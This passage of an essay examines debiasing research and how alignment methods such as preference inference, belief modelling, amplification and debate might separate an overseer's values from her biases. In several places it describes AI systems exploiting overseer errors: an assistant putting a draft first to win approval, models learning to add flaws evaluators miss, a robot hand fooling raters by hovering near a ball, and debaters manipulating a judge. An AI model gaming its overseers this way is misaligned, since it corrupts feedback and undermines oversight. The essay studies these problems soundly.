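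Kahneman recalls in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that he and Tversky had taught and used statistics for years when they noticed that they still trusted findings from small samples far too readily. In a remark on the quotation site QuoteProject, he says his intuitive thinking is "just as prone to overconfidence, extreme predictions, and the planning fallacy" (the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take) as it was before he studied such errors. But he was talking about his intuition, and someone whose intuition never improves can still learn not to rely on it.

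In the video lecture *Cognitive Biases*, the psychologist Laurie Santos calls the persistence of biases in people who should know better the "G.I. Joe fallacy". The name comes from a cartoon that told children knowing was half the battle. For some puzzles, though, knowing is most of what people need to overcome the bias. *Boosting debiasing* describes research in which a short explanation of the right answer often improved people's reasoning, though a sizeable group stayed biased after one session.

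People also have some idea of when a bias is affecting them, but it is too rough to correct a particular judgment. In *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues tested 727 people for 11 biases. People's reports of how much each bias had influenced them correlated with its actual influence at 0.3 to 0.45, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match.

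### Changing the person or changing the task

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions* (Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti, 2024) reviews 100 experiments. Researchers tried to change how people think in 32 of them, changed the decision people faced or its presentation in 62, and did both in six. None of the experiments directly compared the two approaches, so they don't show which works better.

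A common way to change someone's thinking is to have her consider the opposite by listing reasons her first judgment may be wrong. This brings to mind evidence she would otherwise have missed. The reviewer could write down the best case for the second answer before she chooses. This should help if she favours the first answer because she stops looking for merits once she has found some, but it probably won't help if she sees the merits of both and still feels pulled towards the first.

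Feedback shows people how their earlier judgments turned out. Ghassani Swaryandini, who studies debiasing in education, tells EducationHQ that people stay overconfident because nobody corrects them and they mostly remember the times they were right. Weather forecasters find out every day whether it rained, and they are good at judging the chance of rain. But Morewedge and colleagues note that forecasters are overconfident about general knowledge, so what they learn from forecasting doesn't seem to carry over to other subjects.

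Changing the task doesn't require anyone to reason better. Davies and Roy-Stang, in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), suggest giving each policymaker or board member the same options in a different random order, so that order effects cancel out across the group. The coin toss already cancels out order effects for the reviewer's employer, but it doesn't correct the 80 or so wrong verdicts.

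Reading every pair in both orders would go further. If her bias works as she thinks, she would find about 160 pairs in which she picks whichever answer comes first, and she could mark those as ties. Her original verdict was right by luck in half of them, so only about 80 were wrong. She would still be drawn to the first answer as strongly as before, but this would no longer determine any of her verdicts.

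*Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements* (2025), a review of 38 studies, concludes that scoring guides, fixed procedures and changes in presentation consistently worked better than trying to change attitudes or awareness. The studies covered only social biases, such as those about race or gender, and most used simulated decisions. The result still makes sense, because a recruiter who never sees the names on CVs can't use them to favour men. Hiding the names removes the effect of her bias, but she may think as badly of women engineers as before, and her employer doesn't learn whether she endorses the bias.

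### An hour or two of training

Morewedge and colleagues tested whether one training session could have a lasting effect on people's reasoning. In two experiments in Pittsburgh, 481 people either watched a half-hour video about three biases or played a detective game for about an hour. The video defined the biases, gave examples and suggested ways to avoid them. The game also had players make decisions that tended to bring out the biases, then showed them how biased they had been and gave them more practice.

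The first experiment covered the bias blind spot, confirmation bias (looking for evidence that fits what one already believes) and the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character when their situation explains it better. The second covered anchoring (relying too much on the first number one sees), assuming that other people think and feel as one does, and judging probability by similarity. These are the average reductions in bias:

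| Experiment | Training | Straight afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| First | Game | 46% | 35% after 8 weeks |
| First | Video | 19% | 20% after 8 weeks |
| Second | Game | 32% | 24% after 12 weeks |
| Second | Video | 26% | 19% after 12 weeks |

Straight afterwards, people who watched the video were better at recognising the biases than people who played the game, scoring 69 out of 100 in the first experiment compared with 59. Yet the players' own reasoning was less biased. This is good evidence that knowing about a bias and resisting it are different skills, although the game also lasted twice as long as the video.

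The size of the reductions is less certain. Everyone received some training, so the researchers could compare people only with their own earlier scores. Some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test again.

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, used the first game with business students in Paris and did have an untrained group. In an ordinary class, 290 students worked on a case about a racing team that must decide whether to race on a cold day. The case is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Comparing two of its graphs shows that the engine is almost certain to fail, but the story and the prize money favour racing. Nobody told the students that the case was related to the game.

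Of the students who hadn't yet played, 72.2 per cent chose to race, compared with 58.8 per cent of those who had. The training seems to have carried over to a very different problem, but most trained students still made the worse choice. At that rate, the school would have to train seven or eight students, for about an hour and a half each, to get one more good decision on this case. The training would be much more worthwhile if it also improved other decisions, which it might.

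Students picked their own training dates, and the trained group scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection. Adjusting for those scores didn't remove the difference between the groups' choices in the case. Of the students trained 11 days before the case, 56.8 per cent chose to race, compared with 63.2 per cent of those trained six or seven weeks before. That gap could easily be chance, but the second group had only 57 people, so the training's effect could also have faded quite a lot. The researchers say on PsyPost that this is a single field experiment and needs repeating.

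### Whether the effects last and spread

Randomised trials suggest a more modest benefit from training. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 trials with 10,941 participants. The average effect was 0.26 standard deviations, which would put a typical trained student ahead of about 60 per cent of untrained ones. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of distorted results, and researchers may have left some disappointing trials unpublished. It is also unclear how well the training carries over outside the classroom.

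The University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), which announced the review, says that training can reverse erroneous thinking. That is too strong for an effect of this size. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, an article by the reviewers, is more careful. It says that games worked better than lectures and that overconfidence responded well to feedback, but that confirmation bias hardly changed. Students could understand the bias and still look for evidence that they were right.

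This is hard to reconcile with the results from Paris, where the game was meant to reduce confirmation bias. The game may be unusually effective because it combines practice with feedback on several biases. I suspect the Paris result also somewhat overstates the game's effect, since the students weren't randomly assigned.

The most durable effects come from much longer training. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) followed 397 students at an American university, of whom 113 took a semester of critical thinking and the rest took other philosophy courses. The critical thinking teacher introduced each reasoning rule with an easy case, such as eating a candy bar one day and getting acne the next, and invited students to commit to the rule. For the rest of the semester, they practised spotting harder cases where it applied. When they broke the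 rule, the teacher reminded them that they had agreed to it.

Sixteen months later, 94 of the students answered new questions. They rated how much reason some facts gave for a badly supported conclusion, from 1 (none) to 7 (very strong), so lower scores are better:

| Rule | Trained, end of course | Others, end of course | Trained, 16 months later | Others, 16 months later |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
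| Correlation alone doesn't show cause | 2.32 | 4.26 | 3.39 | 4.98 |
| Expect regression to the mean | 2.04 | 4.86 | 3.18 | 4.25 |
| Ignore costs already sunk | 1.54 | 5.38 | 1.86 | 4.17 |
| Compare the best alternative | 2.39 | 5.45 | 2.32 | 4.95 |

The gap between the groups narrowed for all four rules, most of all for regression, but remained large. These results are tentative because only 28 of the trained students replied, students had chosen their own courses, and the later questions had the same format as the ones they had practised. Training made no clear difference to a fifth bias, the gambler's fallacy, but few students in either group had accepted it to begin with.

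Bishop and colleagues say that none of the thousands of students they have taught has publicly refused to commit to the rules. A student might keep quiet to avoid arguing with the person who marks her work. But if most of them were sincere, they had been making errors they would have rejected if they had noticed that a familiar rule applied. Those errors were closer to lapses than to signs of approval, and correcting them took a semester of practice.

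### Keeping the intuition and correcting the result

Some biases are easier to correct for than to remove. Suppose a planner's records show that her estimates average 70 per cent of the time jobs take. When a job feels like 100 days' work, she divides by 0.7 and writes 143 days in the schedule.

Her intuition will underestimate the next job too. But if someone asks how long this one will take, she says 143 days, and she treats the 100 as a reading from an instrument with a known fault. So she doesn't endorse her first estimate, and she needn't approve of her tendency to underestimate. She can still have a good reason to consult her intuition, because it may reflect a difficult client or an unusual site, which an average of past jobs can't.

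Dividing by 0.7 is slightly too simple, because it is exactly right only if every estimate is 70 per cent of the true duration. Suppose that half her estimates are 50 per cent of the true duration and half are 90 per cent, and that a 100-day estimate is equally likely to be of either kind. The job will then take either 200 days or 111, which averages about 156, whereas dividing by 0.7 gives about 143. She would do better to work out the average ratio of actual to estimated time for past jobs with similar estimates, and multiply her new estimate by that. This would make her right on average, though individual estimates could still be wrong.

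Knowing about the correction can also make it less accurate. If she starts padding her estimates, she might guess 90 days for a job that takes 100, and dividing by 0.7 would give 129. She needs to write down her first estimate before adjusting it, and to keep checking the adjusted estimates against how long the jobs take.

She also has to use the corrected figure. If she writes 143 in the schedule but promises the client 100, the client still gets the biased estimate. Kahneman once belonged to a team that made something like this mistake while writing a textbook on decision making. According to LitCharts, a publisher of study guides, the team estimated that a finished draft would take 1.5 to 2.5 years. A colleague then recalled that similar teams had taken at least seven years, if they finished at all. Kahneman's team carried on anyway, and the book took eight years.

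Kahneman calls the team's method the inside view, which LitCharts' *Thinking, Fast and Slow* explains as a forecast based on the work they had already done. The outside view starts from how long similar projects took. The team could have taken it with almost no effort, since their colleague had just given them the figures. They carried on anyway, which Kahneman later described as irrational, so a person can ignore even an easy correction without approving of the judgment she acts on.

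The reviewer has no number to adjust, because her form asks only which answer is better. If it asked for a score out of 100 for each answer, she could find out how many extra points she gives to the one she reads first. Because the coin toss decides the order, first and second answers should be equally good on average, so any lasting difference in their scores would come from the order. She or a program could then subtract that difference from the first answer's score.

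### Turning down a remedy

Suppose instead that the planner has no records because, five years ago, she turned down a colleague's offer to log her estimates. She must give a forecast by tomorrow and can't tell how far off it will be. She can truthfully say that she can't correct it, but that seems a poor excuse.

Aristotle discusses a similar case in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, that of a man who falls ill because he ignored his doctors. The man can't get well just by wishing to, but he could once have avoided the illness. Frankfurt would excuse the planner for still having the habit if she now renounces it and struggles against it. I think Aristotle is closer to the truth about her missed deadlines, because she could have prevented them with very little trouble.

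But this is an argument about blame, and she can be to blame for a bias that she has never endorsed. If she knew that she underestimated and refused because she decided that fixing it wasn't worth the bother, she endorsed leaving the bias in place. If she refused because she thought her estimates were fine, she didn't endorse even that, though she may have been careless. She didn't approve of underestimating in either case. She may also have regretted the refusal ever since, so even if she endorsed leaving the bias in place five years ago, she may not endorse it now.

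People can miss a chance to reduce a bias without choosing to keep it. The business school in Paris offered free training to 318 students and 316 signed up, but 22 of those scheduled to train after the case didn't attend. The school had told them only that the training could improve their "managerial decision-making ability". They missed it without having learned that they had a particular bias, and some were probably just busy.

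Refusing a remedy is better evidence of endorsing a bias when the person knows about the bias and has good reason to think the remedy works. The reviewer who is saving effort can reasonably turn down a second reading of every pair, since each correction would take her at least 37 minutes. If she were offered an hour's training that would remove a third of her bias, she could no longer say that correction takes too long, because the training would prevent about 27 wrong verdicts in her next 1,000, at a little over two minutes each. She could still reasonably doubt that the training would work, since none of these researchers trained people to stop favouring the first of two answers.

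## Telling an overseer's values from an overseer's errors

The reviewer is an overseer, a person whose judgments developers use to train, evaluate or approve an AI system. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that an AI trained on human behaviour may mistake people's irrationalities for values and then optimise for them. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. A system could correctly predict each time this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

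If keeping a known bias amounted to endorsing it, developers could tell overseers about their biases, wait, and count any that remained as values. The system would then infer that the smoker values smoking, the planner likes finishing late, and the reviewer likes first answers.

The coin toss limits the damage only until an AI controls the order, for example when an assistant shows her several drafts. If the assistant has learned that she favors whichever answer comes first, it can please her by moving a draft to the top instead of improving it.

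### Why behaviour doesn't settle it

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what someone wants from what she does. Researchers usually assume that she picks the best option, or at least picks better options more often. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer could learn without assuming anything about how rational the person is.

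They divide a person into two parts. Her reward function, R, gives a number for how much she wants each thing she might do in each situation. Her planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and contains all her skill, bias and confusion. If π is her behaviour, then

p(R) = π

The observer sees only π, and many pairs of p and R produce it, much as 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 both make 12. Every possible R fits, because some planner p ignores R and always produces π.

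Suppose the reviewer's habit follows an exact rule. Let v be how many points better the first answer is than the second, which is negative if the first is worse. She chooses the first answer whenever

v + 1 > 0

So she picks it when it is better, when the two are equal, and when it is worse by less than a point. At least five accounts of her predict exactly these choices:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
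|---|---|
| The better answer | She adds a point to the first answer by mistake |
| The better answer, but being first is worth a point to her | Perfectly |
| The worse answer, and being first costs a point | She always picks what she wants least |
| Nothing | By rote, following the rule |
| To do whatever the rule says | Perfectly |

More comparisons from the overseer wouldn't help, because the accounts predict the same choice for every pair she could read. Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even for an observer who knows what she would do in every possible situation.

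Suppose someone offers an overseer an effortless cure for her bias toward first answers. If she accepts, the natural conclusion is that she never liked first answers, but she could also like them and have accepted by mistake. Her choice is evidence of what she values only if people usually accept what they want and refuse what they don't. That assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from people's choices alone.

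Scientists who have too many explanations often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that generates them both. They argue that this doesn't help:

1. Any pair that fits has to generate the person's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
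2. The account on which she wants nothing and acts by rote needs that program and very little else, so it is about as simple as any account can be.
3. A sensible account must also record how strong each of her biases is and when it operates, so it is probably longer.
4. Reversing both her wants and her planner takes little more than two minus signs. An account on which she wants the opposite of what she really wants is therefore about as simple as the true one.

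The third step is a conjecture, and all four depend on using a reasonable programming language, which nobody has managed to define. But the fourth step doesn't rely on the third, and it is enough to show that the observer can't use simplicity to tell even whether the reviewer prefers good answers to bad ones. Simplicity also gives no reason to call her extra point a mistake, because moving it from her planner to her wants leaves the description about the same length.

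How someone reaches a decision may help separate their values from their errors when the decision alone doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out the odds. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have taken his confident play as a sign that he holds those cards. If the steps of her reasoning were written out as a program, a reader could see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But the reader would have to know what each step stood for, and nobody can yet label the steps in a human brain.

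### Using regret and what people say

People often agree about what someone else wants and what that person gets wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which lead them to prefer one account of behaviour over another that fits it equally well. "Whoever keeps a known bias endorses it" is such an assumption. Under it, the reviewer's extra point would count as something she wants, even if she regretted every verdict it changed.

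Her regret could support a better assumption. In the blog post *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong considers treating expressions of regret as accurate. Suppose someone has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and says he is happy if he gets the sword and unhappy if he gets the phone. If his words are accurate, he prefers the sword. He might still be very irrational, because he could want the sword, try to lie about it, and tell the truth by mistake. But if he also keeps trying to get swords, the simplest remaining explanation is that he wants them and is fairly sensible. So once an assumption about regret has ruled out some explanations, simplicity is useful again for choosing among the rest.

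Regret could also separate some of the reviewers. The one who is saving effort may be sorry about the 80 wrong verdicts but not about reading each pair once, which suggests that she wants both to give fair verdicts and to save time. The akratic reviewer is sorry about reading once. The one who approves of her habit isn't sorry about either.

However, regret isn't always sincere. Someone who thanks a formal relative for an iPhone may still have wanted the sword. Armstrong suggests asking people when their regret is likely to be genuine, but the system then depends on those answers being right. An AI that relied on regret alone might also try to minimise it, perhaps most easily by stopping people from finding out about their mistakes.

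In a second post, *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong considers using everything people say about their own values and reasoning. People lie and deceive themselves, and a developer who hires others to label the lies only collects more human opinions. The experiments on choice blindness raise the same difficulty, since people sincerely explained choices they had never made.

Armstrong also asks why everyone treats anchoring as a bias. Nobody says they value owning things at prices close to random numbers they have just heard. If the seller compliments some buyers and insults others, and the complimented buyers pay more, that looks less like a bias. If the exchange will also be broadcast, paying more looks quite rational. Armstrong thinks judgments of rationality rest largely on a theory of what shouldn't matter, and that people tend to dismiss small, isolated preferences as quirks they could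 lose without becoming a different person.

By that standard a liking for first answers is a quirk, and a developer could reasonably ignore it. But a commenter on the post points out that somebody might enjoy anchoring and pay extra for it, as other people pay for entertainment. A reviewer could enjoy favouring first answers in the same way. Armstrong accepts that different people and cultures would draw the line between values and errors in different places. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Slovic and Tversky's experiment on Allais's gambles as evidence of this disagreement.

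### Building the bias into the model

A developer who already knows which bias to expect can describe it mathematically and work backwards from someone's choices to her wants. Evans and colleagues did this for temptation. In their model, people discount a reward that is d days away according to

value = reward ÷ (1 + kd)

where k measures impatience. If k is 0.2, $100 now is worth 100, and $110 tomorrow is worth about 92, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth about 14.3 and $110 in 31 days about 15.3, so she plans to wait for the larger sum. A month later, she takes the $100 after all.

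Evans and colleagues applied the model to someone who sets out for lunch three times and ends up at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model without temptation infers that she prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as a random error. Their model gives a 59 per cent probability that she prefers the café but gives in when she passes the doughnuts. That is only slightly better than even, but it shows how a system could represent an akratic person. When 120 people rated explanations of similar trips, they gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. They had already seen earlier trips suggesting that the person liked the café.

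This approach can go badly wrong if the developer picks the wrong bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A system that attributed this behaviour to impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

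Shah and colleagues tried to have a system learn the bias from data instead. They simulated 12 kinds of decision-maker moving around small grids in search of rewards. Some were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and half of them also made random errors. The researchers inferred what each one wanted, then measured how much of the available reward an ideal planner would collect by pursuing the inferred wants:

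| How the system treated the decision-maker's planning | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---:|
| Assumed perfect choices | 67.0% |
| Assumed better choices were more likely | 79.7% |
| Learned it from tasks where the wants were known | 89.5% |
| Learned it, starting from nearly perfect choices | 86.4% |
| Learned it, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

The last row is expected from Armstrong and Mindermann's result, since a system that has to learn both the wants and the planning from scratch cannot tell them apart. The two rows above it show that fairly weak assumptions can be enough to separate them.

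Shah and colleagues were less impressed by their own method, because the neural network that learned the planning was imprecise. For a perfectly rational decision-maker, an exact planner achieved 98.1 per cent and the learned ones about 87. They conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. That is true for the decision-makers who made no random errors, but the exact planner did very badly with several who made them, and it averaged only 71.9 per cent across all 12. All the decision-makers were simulated, so the experiment can't show how well either method would work on people.

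A developer could treat the reviewer in a similar way, by mixing in pairs where one answer contains a planted error. If she misses the error more often when the faulty answer comes first, the developer can estimate how much the order sways her and subtract that effect from her other judgments. This assumes that she wants to avoid the errors and that the order sways her equally in ordinary pairs. Shah and colleagues call their own version of the second assumption very strong, because people probably have different biases in different tasks.

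An observer who understands a bias can even use it to learn what a person values. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a hole, with rewards of different sizes beyond it. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so an observer can't tell from her choice which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more.

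The same knowledge also makes people easier to exploit. Gorman and Armstrong modelled a recommendation system with different amounts of information about its users, and concluded that it is more dangerous for an AI to know people's irrationalities than their values. An AI that knows the reviewer's bias can win her approval by presenting its answer first, without giving her anything she wants. They recommend that AI learn values directly, rather than learning biases and deducing values from behaviour. But if the AI learns values by asking people, the developer still has to make an assumption about when to believe them.

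### Modelling what the overseer believed

Some bad feedback comes from an overseer who wants the right thing but is mistaken about what the AI did. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because the camera angle made it look like it was holding the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting such feedback based on what the person believed she saw. Her approval then counts in favour of grasping the ball, not hovering in front of it.

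In their theory, an overseer cares about certain features of what an AI does. Her feedback is a sum over those features:

score = sum of (how far she believes the feature is present × how much she values it)

Suppose an overseer values working code at 5 points and a security flaw at −8. She gives a program 5 because it works and she has missed its flaw, though by her own values it deserves −3. If she misses every flaw, her scores would be the same whatever value she placed on flaws, even a positive one, and a system trained on them could learn to add flaws.

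Now suppose she also reads a working program, notices a flaw in it, and gives it −3. A developer who knows what she noticed in each program can compare this with the 5 points she gives for working code and work out that she deducts 8 points for a flaw. The developer can then correct the first program's score to −3, although she never found the flaw in it. In Lang and Forré's terms, the ambiguity has disappeared, as it does whenever the things she believes she has seen vary enough to show how much she values each feature separately.

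The difficulty is finding out what the overseer believed. Lang and Forré suggest using a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) to represent what really happened, and a version adapted to reflect the overseer's thinking to represent her beliefs. Developers might get that version by prompting the model to imitate a typical human evaluator's thinking, training it further, or using an earlier, less capable copy that may have the same blind spots as the overseer. They call these ideas preliminary, and their paper is theoretical.

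Their approach would help with the reviewer if reading an answer first makes her think it is clearer or more accurate than it is, because the developer could correct her beliefs and leave her values alone. It would help less if she sees both answers accurately and still favours the first. Her extra point would then not reflect a false belief about either answer, and the system might have to record it as something she values.

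### Asking what people would want after reflection

A developer could try to predict what people would want if they made fewer errors, instead of sorting what they do into values and errors. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces this idea with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Anyone who wants to help Fred should consider that he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.

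Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI would also have to determine which of a person's desires she wants it to consider. It would exclude the reviewer's bias if she wishes she didn't have it, whether she keeps it through weakness, inability or lack of time.

He was wary of taking such predictions too far. He called a prediction short-distance if the person would readily agree once someone explained it, and long-distance if she would find it incomprehensible. He thought that people helping their friends should keep to short distances, and that if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should accept the friend's decision. He wanted an AI to require much stronger agreement among people's predicted wishes before doing something specific than before preventing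 something. Where those wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory, he thought a young AI should stop or call a programmer rather than guess.

According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it. The same page lists its main problems, which are that such a system would be very hard to build and that people's values might not converge.

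Knowing more could also turn people against values they now hold. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, discuss arguments that natural selection shaped human values without tracking whether they were correct. They compare learning this to learning that you believe baobabs are native to Australia only because someone gave you a pill that causes the belief. The belief might still be true, but you have lost your reason for holding it. Philosophers have used such arguments against the desire for retribution and against favouring one's own species. Dale and Saad call the arguments extremely controversial, so it is hard to predict whether someone who had heard them all would keep those values or call them errors.

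The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the problem starts earlier, with the choice of how to idealise someone. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), he imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons he can't explain to the present Joe, who would rather have happy puppies. Carlsmith doubts there is always a fact about whether such a version has seen something precious or become alien.

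Less exotic cases raise the same problem. Suppose a novel with no false statements turns most of its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Whether she values her own interests above everyone else's then depends on whether her idealised self has read it. The order in which she reads things might matter too, even if she eventually reads everything.

Developers could let people choose how their own values are idealised, but Carlsmith objects that people have conflicting views about how they want to reflect, and can be wrong about it. He also asks why a wish about one's desires should outrank the desires themselves, which is close to Watson's objection to Frankfurt. Letting the idealised self approve the process afterwards doesn't help, because someone brainwashed into fanaticism might well approve of the brainwashing.

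Carlsmith's argument is a particular problem for a developer who hopes that idealisation will separate an overseer's values from her errors. In many proposals, the idealised overseer is supposed to be free of bias. But to remove her biases, the developer must already know which of her tendencies are biases, and Carlsmith asks what could count as a bias in someone's values if there is no independent truth about what is valuable.

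He allows that different idealisations might lead to the same values, or to values similar enough that the differences don't matter, just as some people are clearly bald although nobody can say exactly where baldness begins. The reviewer's bias may be such a case, because she might drop it if she knew more, had more time or were more the person she wishes she were, and few people would defend an idealisation that made her newly fond of first answers. Idealisations are more likely to lead to different results for the people in Cusimano and Lombrozo's experiments who let respect for others affect how they judged evidence, and who thought it had the right amount of influence. A developer who wanted them to be more accurate would remove that influence as a bias, but one who wanted them to be more respectful might strengthen it.

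## What changes when the human overseer has AI help

Developers can't consult an idealised version of an overseer, but they can give the real one AI help. An amplified overseer has AI systems that gather evidence for her, argue both sides of a question, or answer the smaller parts of a question that is too big for one person. Developers want this because AI systems now produce work that people struggle to check. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists biased and context-sensitive judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision. AI help might show an overseer which of her verdicts depended on order and let her fix them in minutes. It might also spread her bias through a much larger system, or persuade her to approve of the bias.

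### Splitting a question among copies

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a thought experiment in which a person answers a hard question by consulting copies of herself, who can consult further copies, and so on. He thought this was the best way he had of defining a person's "enlightened judgment". Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turn the idea into a training method:

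1. A person splits a question into smaller ones.
2. An AI model answers each of the smaller questions.
3. The person combines those answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the model to produce that final answer directly.
5. The person uses the improved model to tackle harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

At first the model's answers are useless and the person does all the work. If the training succeeds, the model eventually answers roughly as an enormous team of copies of that person would. According to OpenAI, the method assumes that someone who can't do a whole task can still pick out clear smaller parts of it.

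Christiano and colleagues point out that the goal is only implicit in how the person splits questions and combines answers. No separate standard defines a good answer, so the model learns her habits along with her aims. Their experiments don't show how much harm this does, because they used a hand-written program in place of the person, on puzzles such as finding the distance between two points in a network.

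Suppose a planner splits 1,000 days of work into 100 jobs of 10 days each. Her estimate for each job is 10 per cent too low on average, and also off at random by about two days. When she adds up the estimates, most of the random errors cancel, leaving the total off by about 20 days, or 2 per cent. Her bias doesn't cancel, and takes 100 days off the total. Suppose totals also always look too big to her, so she trims 10 per cent each time she combines estimates. If she combines them in two stages, the schedule comes to 729 days. The model learns to give estimates like that one, and in the next round they become parts of the estimate for a bigger project.

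Splitting a question can also remove a bias. The reviewer could ask one assistant to list the mistakes in the first answer and another to list the mistakes in the second. Neither assistant can favour the answer it reads first, because it reads only one, though the reviewer might still favour the first list. If she thought first impressions should count, she would have no reason to split the question this way. So when she is free to choose how to split a question, her choice is some evidence of which habits she regards as faults.

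Critics have asked why a system made of trustworthy parts should itself be trustworthy. Christiano replies in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* that his argument doesn't rest on that principle. He thinks systems become dangerous through particular pressures in how they optimise, and he wants to combine weak agents without adding such pressures. That is a reasonable answer to the critics, but it doesn't help the planner, whose schedule shrank to 729 days without any dangerous optimisation.

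### Letting two AIs argue

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggests having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. In one example, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater looks for the point that the other will find hardest to answer, rather than listing everything that matters about either place, so one short exchange can stand in for a vast number of possible ones.

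The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. In a mathematical version with perfect debaters and a judge limited to quick calculations, debate can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which includes working out perfect play in many board games. A judge who just checks proposed answers can settle only problems in NP, the class whose solutions are quick to check.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below 128, and how many of those are below 64. If her total is wrong, she must be wrong about at least one of the two halves. Bob picks that half, Alice divides it again, and after seven steps they disagree about a single number, which the judge checks. There are 31 primes below 128, but Alice says 32 because she counts 91. Bob leads the debate to 91, and the judge, who thinks 91 is prime, declares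 Alice the winner. The judge's mistake about one number in 128 decided the debate. Bob could have won if the rules had let him point out that 7 × 13 is 91, but not every mistaken belief has such a short refutation.

People are also prone to belief bias, judging an argument by what they already believe instead of by its logic. Irving and colleagues expect strong debaters to learn to influence this bias, which would help if it is easier to weaken than to strengthen, and do harm otherwise. A debater gains by exposing a bias that favours the opponent, which gives some reason for hope. If the judge tends to side with whoever speaks first, the second speaker can benefit from telling her so. But once both debaters have learned to sound confident, neither gains much by mentioning her liking for confident claims. In the only formal experiment that Irving and colleagues report, debate raised the judge's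 accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent, but the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from six pixels, and it had no beliefs for the debaters to exploit.

### Errors in unknown places

In May 2025, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute proposed a way to make debate withstand some human error. They assume that the judge is wrong about at most a fraction ε of the questions in a set, and that nobody knows which ones. They leave errors whose location is known to other remedies, such as a standard correction to a planner's estimates.

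The reviewer knows which way her bias pushes her but not which 80 of her 1,000 verdicts it made wrong, so for now those errors have to be counted in ε, which must be at least 8 per cent. If an AI assistant identified the 160 pairs in which her choice depends on order, she could treat them as known errors and ε could be smaller.

The collection of questions matters as much as ε does. Suppose a judge is wrong about 200 of 10,000 ordinary questions, so that ε is 2 per cent. Debaters don't choose ordinary questions for her, and one who is defending a falsehood does best by steering her to one of the 200. If 50 debates all end on questions from that group, she gives 50 wrong answers. Her error rate has risen from 2 to 100 per cent, although she judges exactly as she did before. More generally, if debate makes no question more than k times as common as it was in the ordinary collection, then

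error rate in debates ≤ k × ε

When ε is 2 per cent and k is 5, the judge can be wrong in at most 10 per cent of debates. When k is 50, the limit is 100 per cent, so it offers no protection.

To fix this, the researchers let Bob, who attacks Alice's claim, choose any set of questions that makes up no more than a fraction ε of the collection. Whenever the debate reaches one of those questions, he can replace the judge's answer with his own. If both debaters had unlimited ability, Alice would win only with an argument that could survive errors on any such set.

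In the example, if all 10,000 questions are equally common, Bob could overrule the judge on 200 of them. Suppose Alice's claim depends on the majority of 500 separate judgments, all of which favour her. If Bob reverses 200 of them, she still wins by 300 to 200. If her claim depends on only 300 judgments, she loses by 200 to 100. She also loses if it depends on a single judgment, even if the judge was right about it. The rule therefore blocks many true claims along with the false ones. The questions on a specialised topic might make up less than 2 per cent of the collection, so Bob could overrule the judge on every one.

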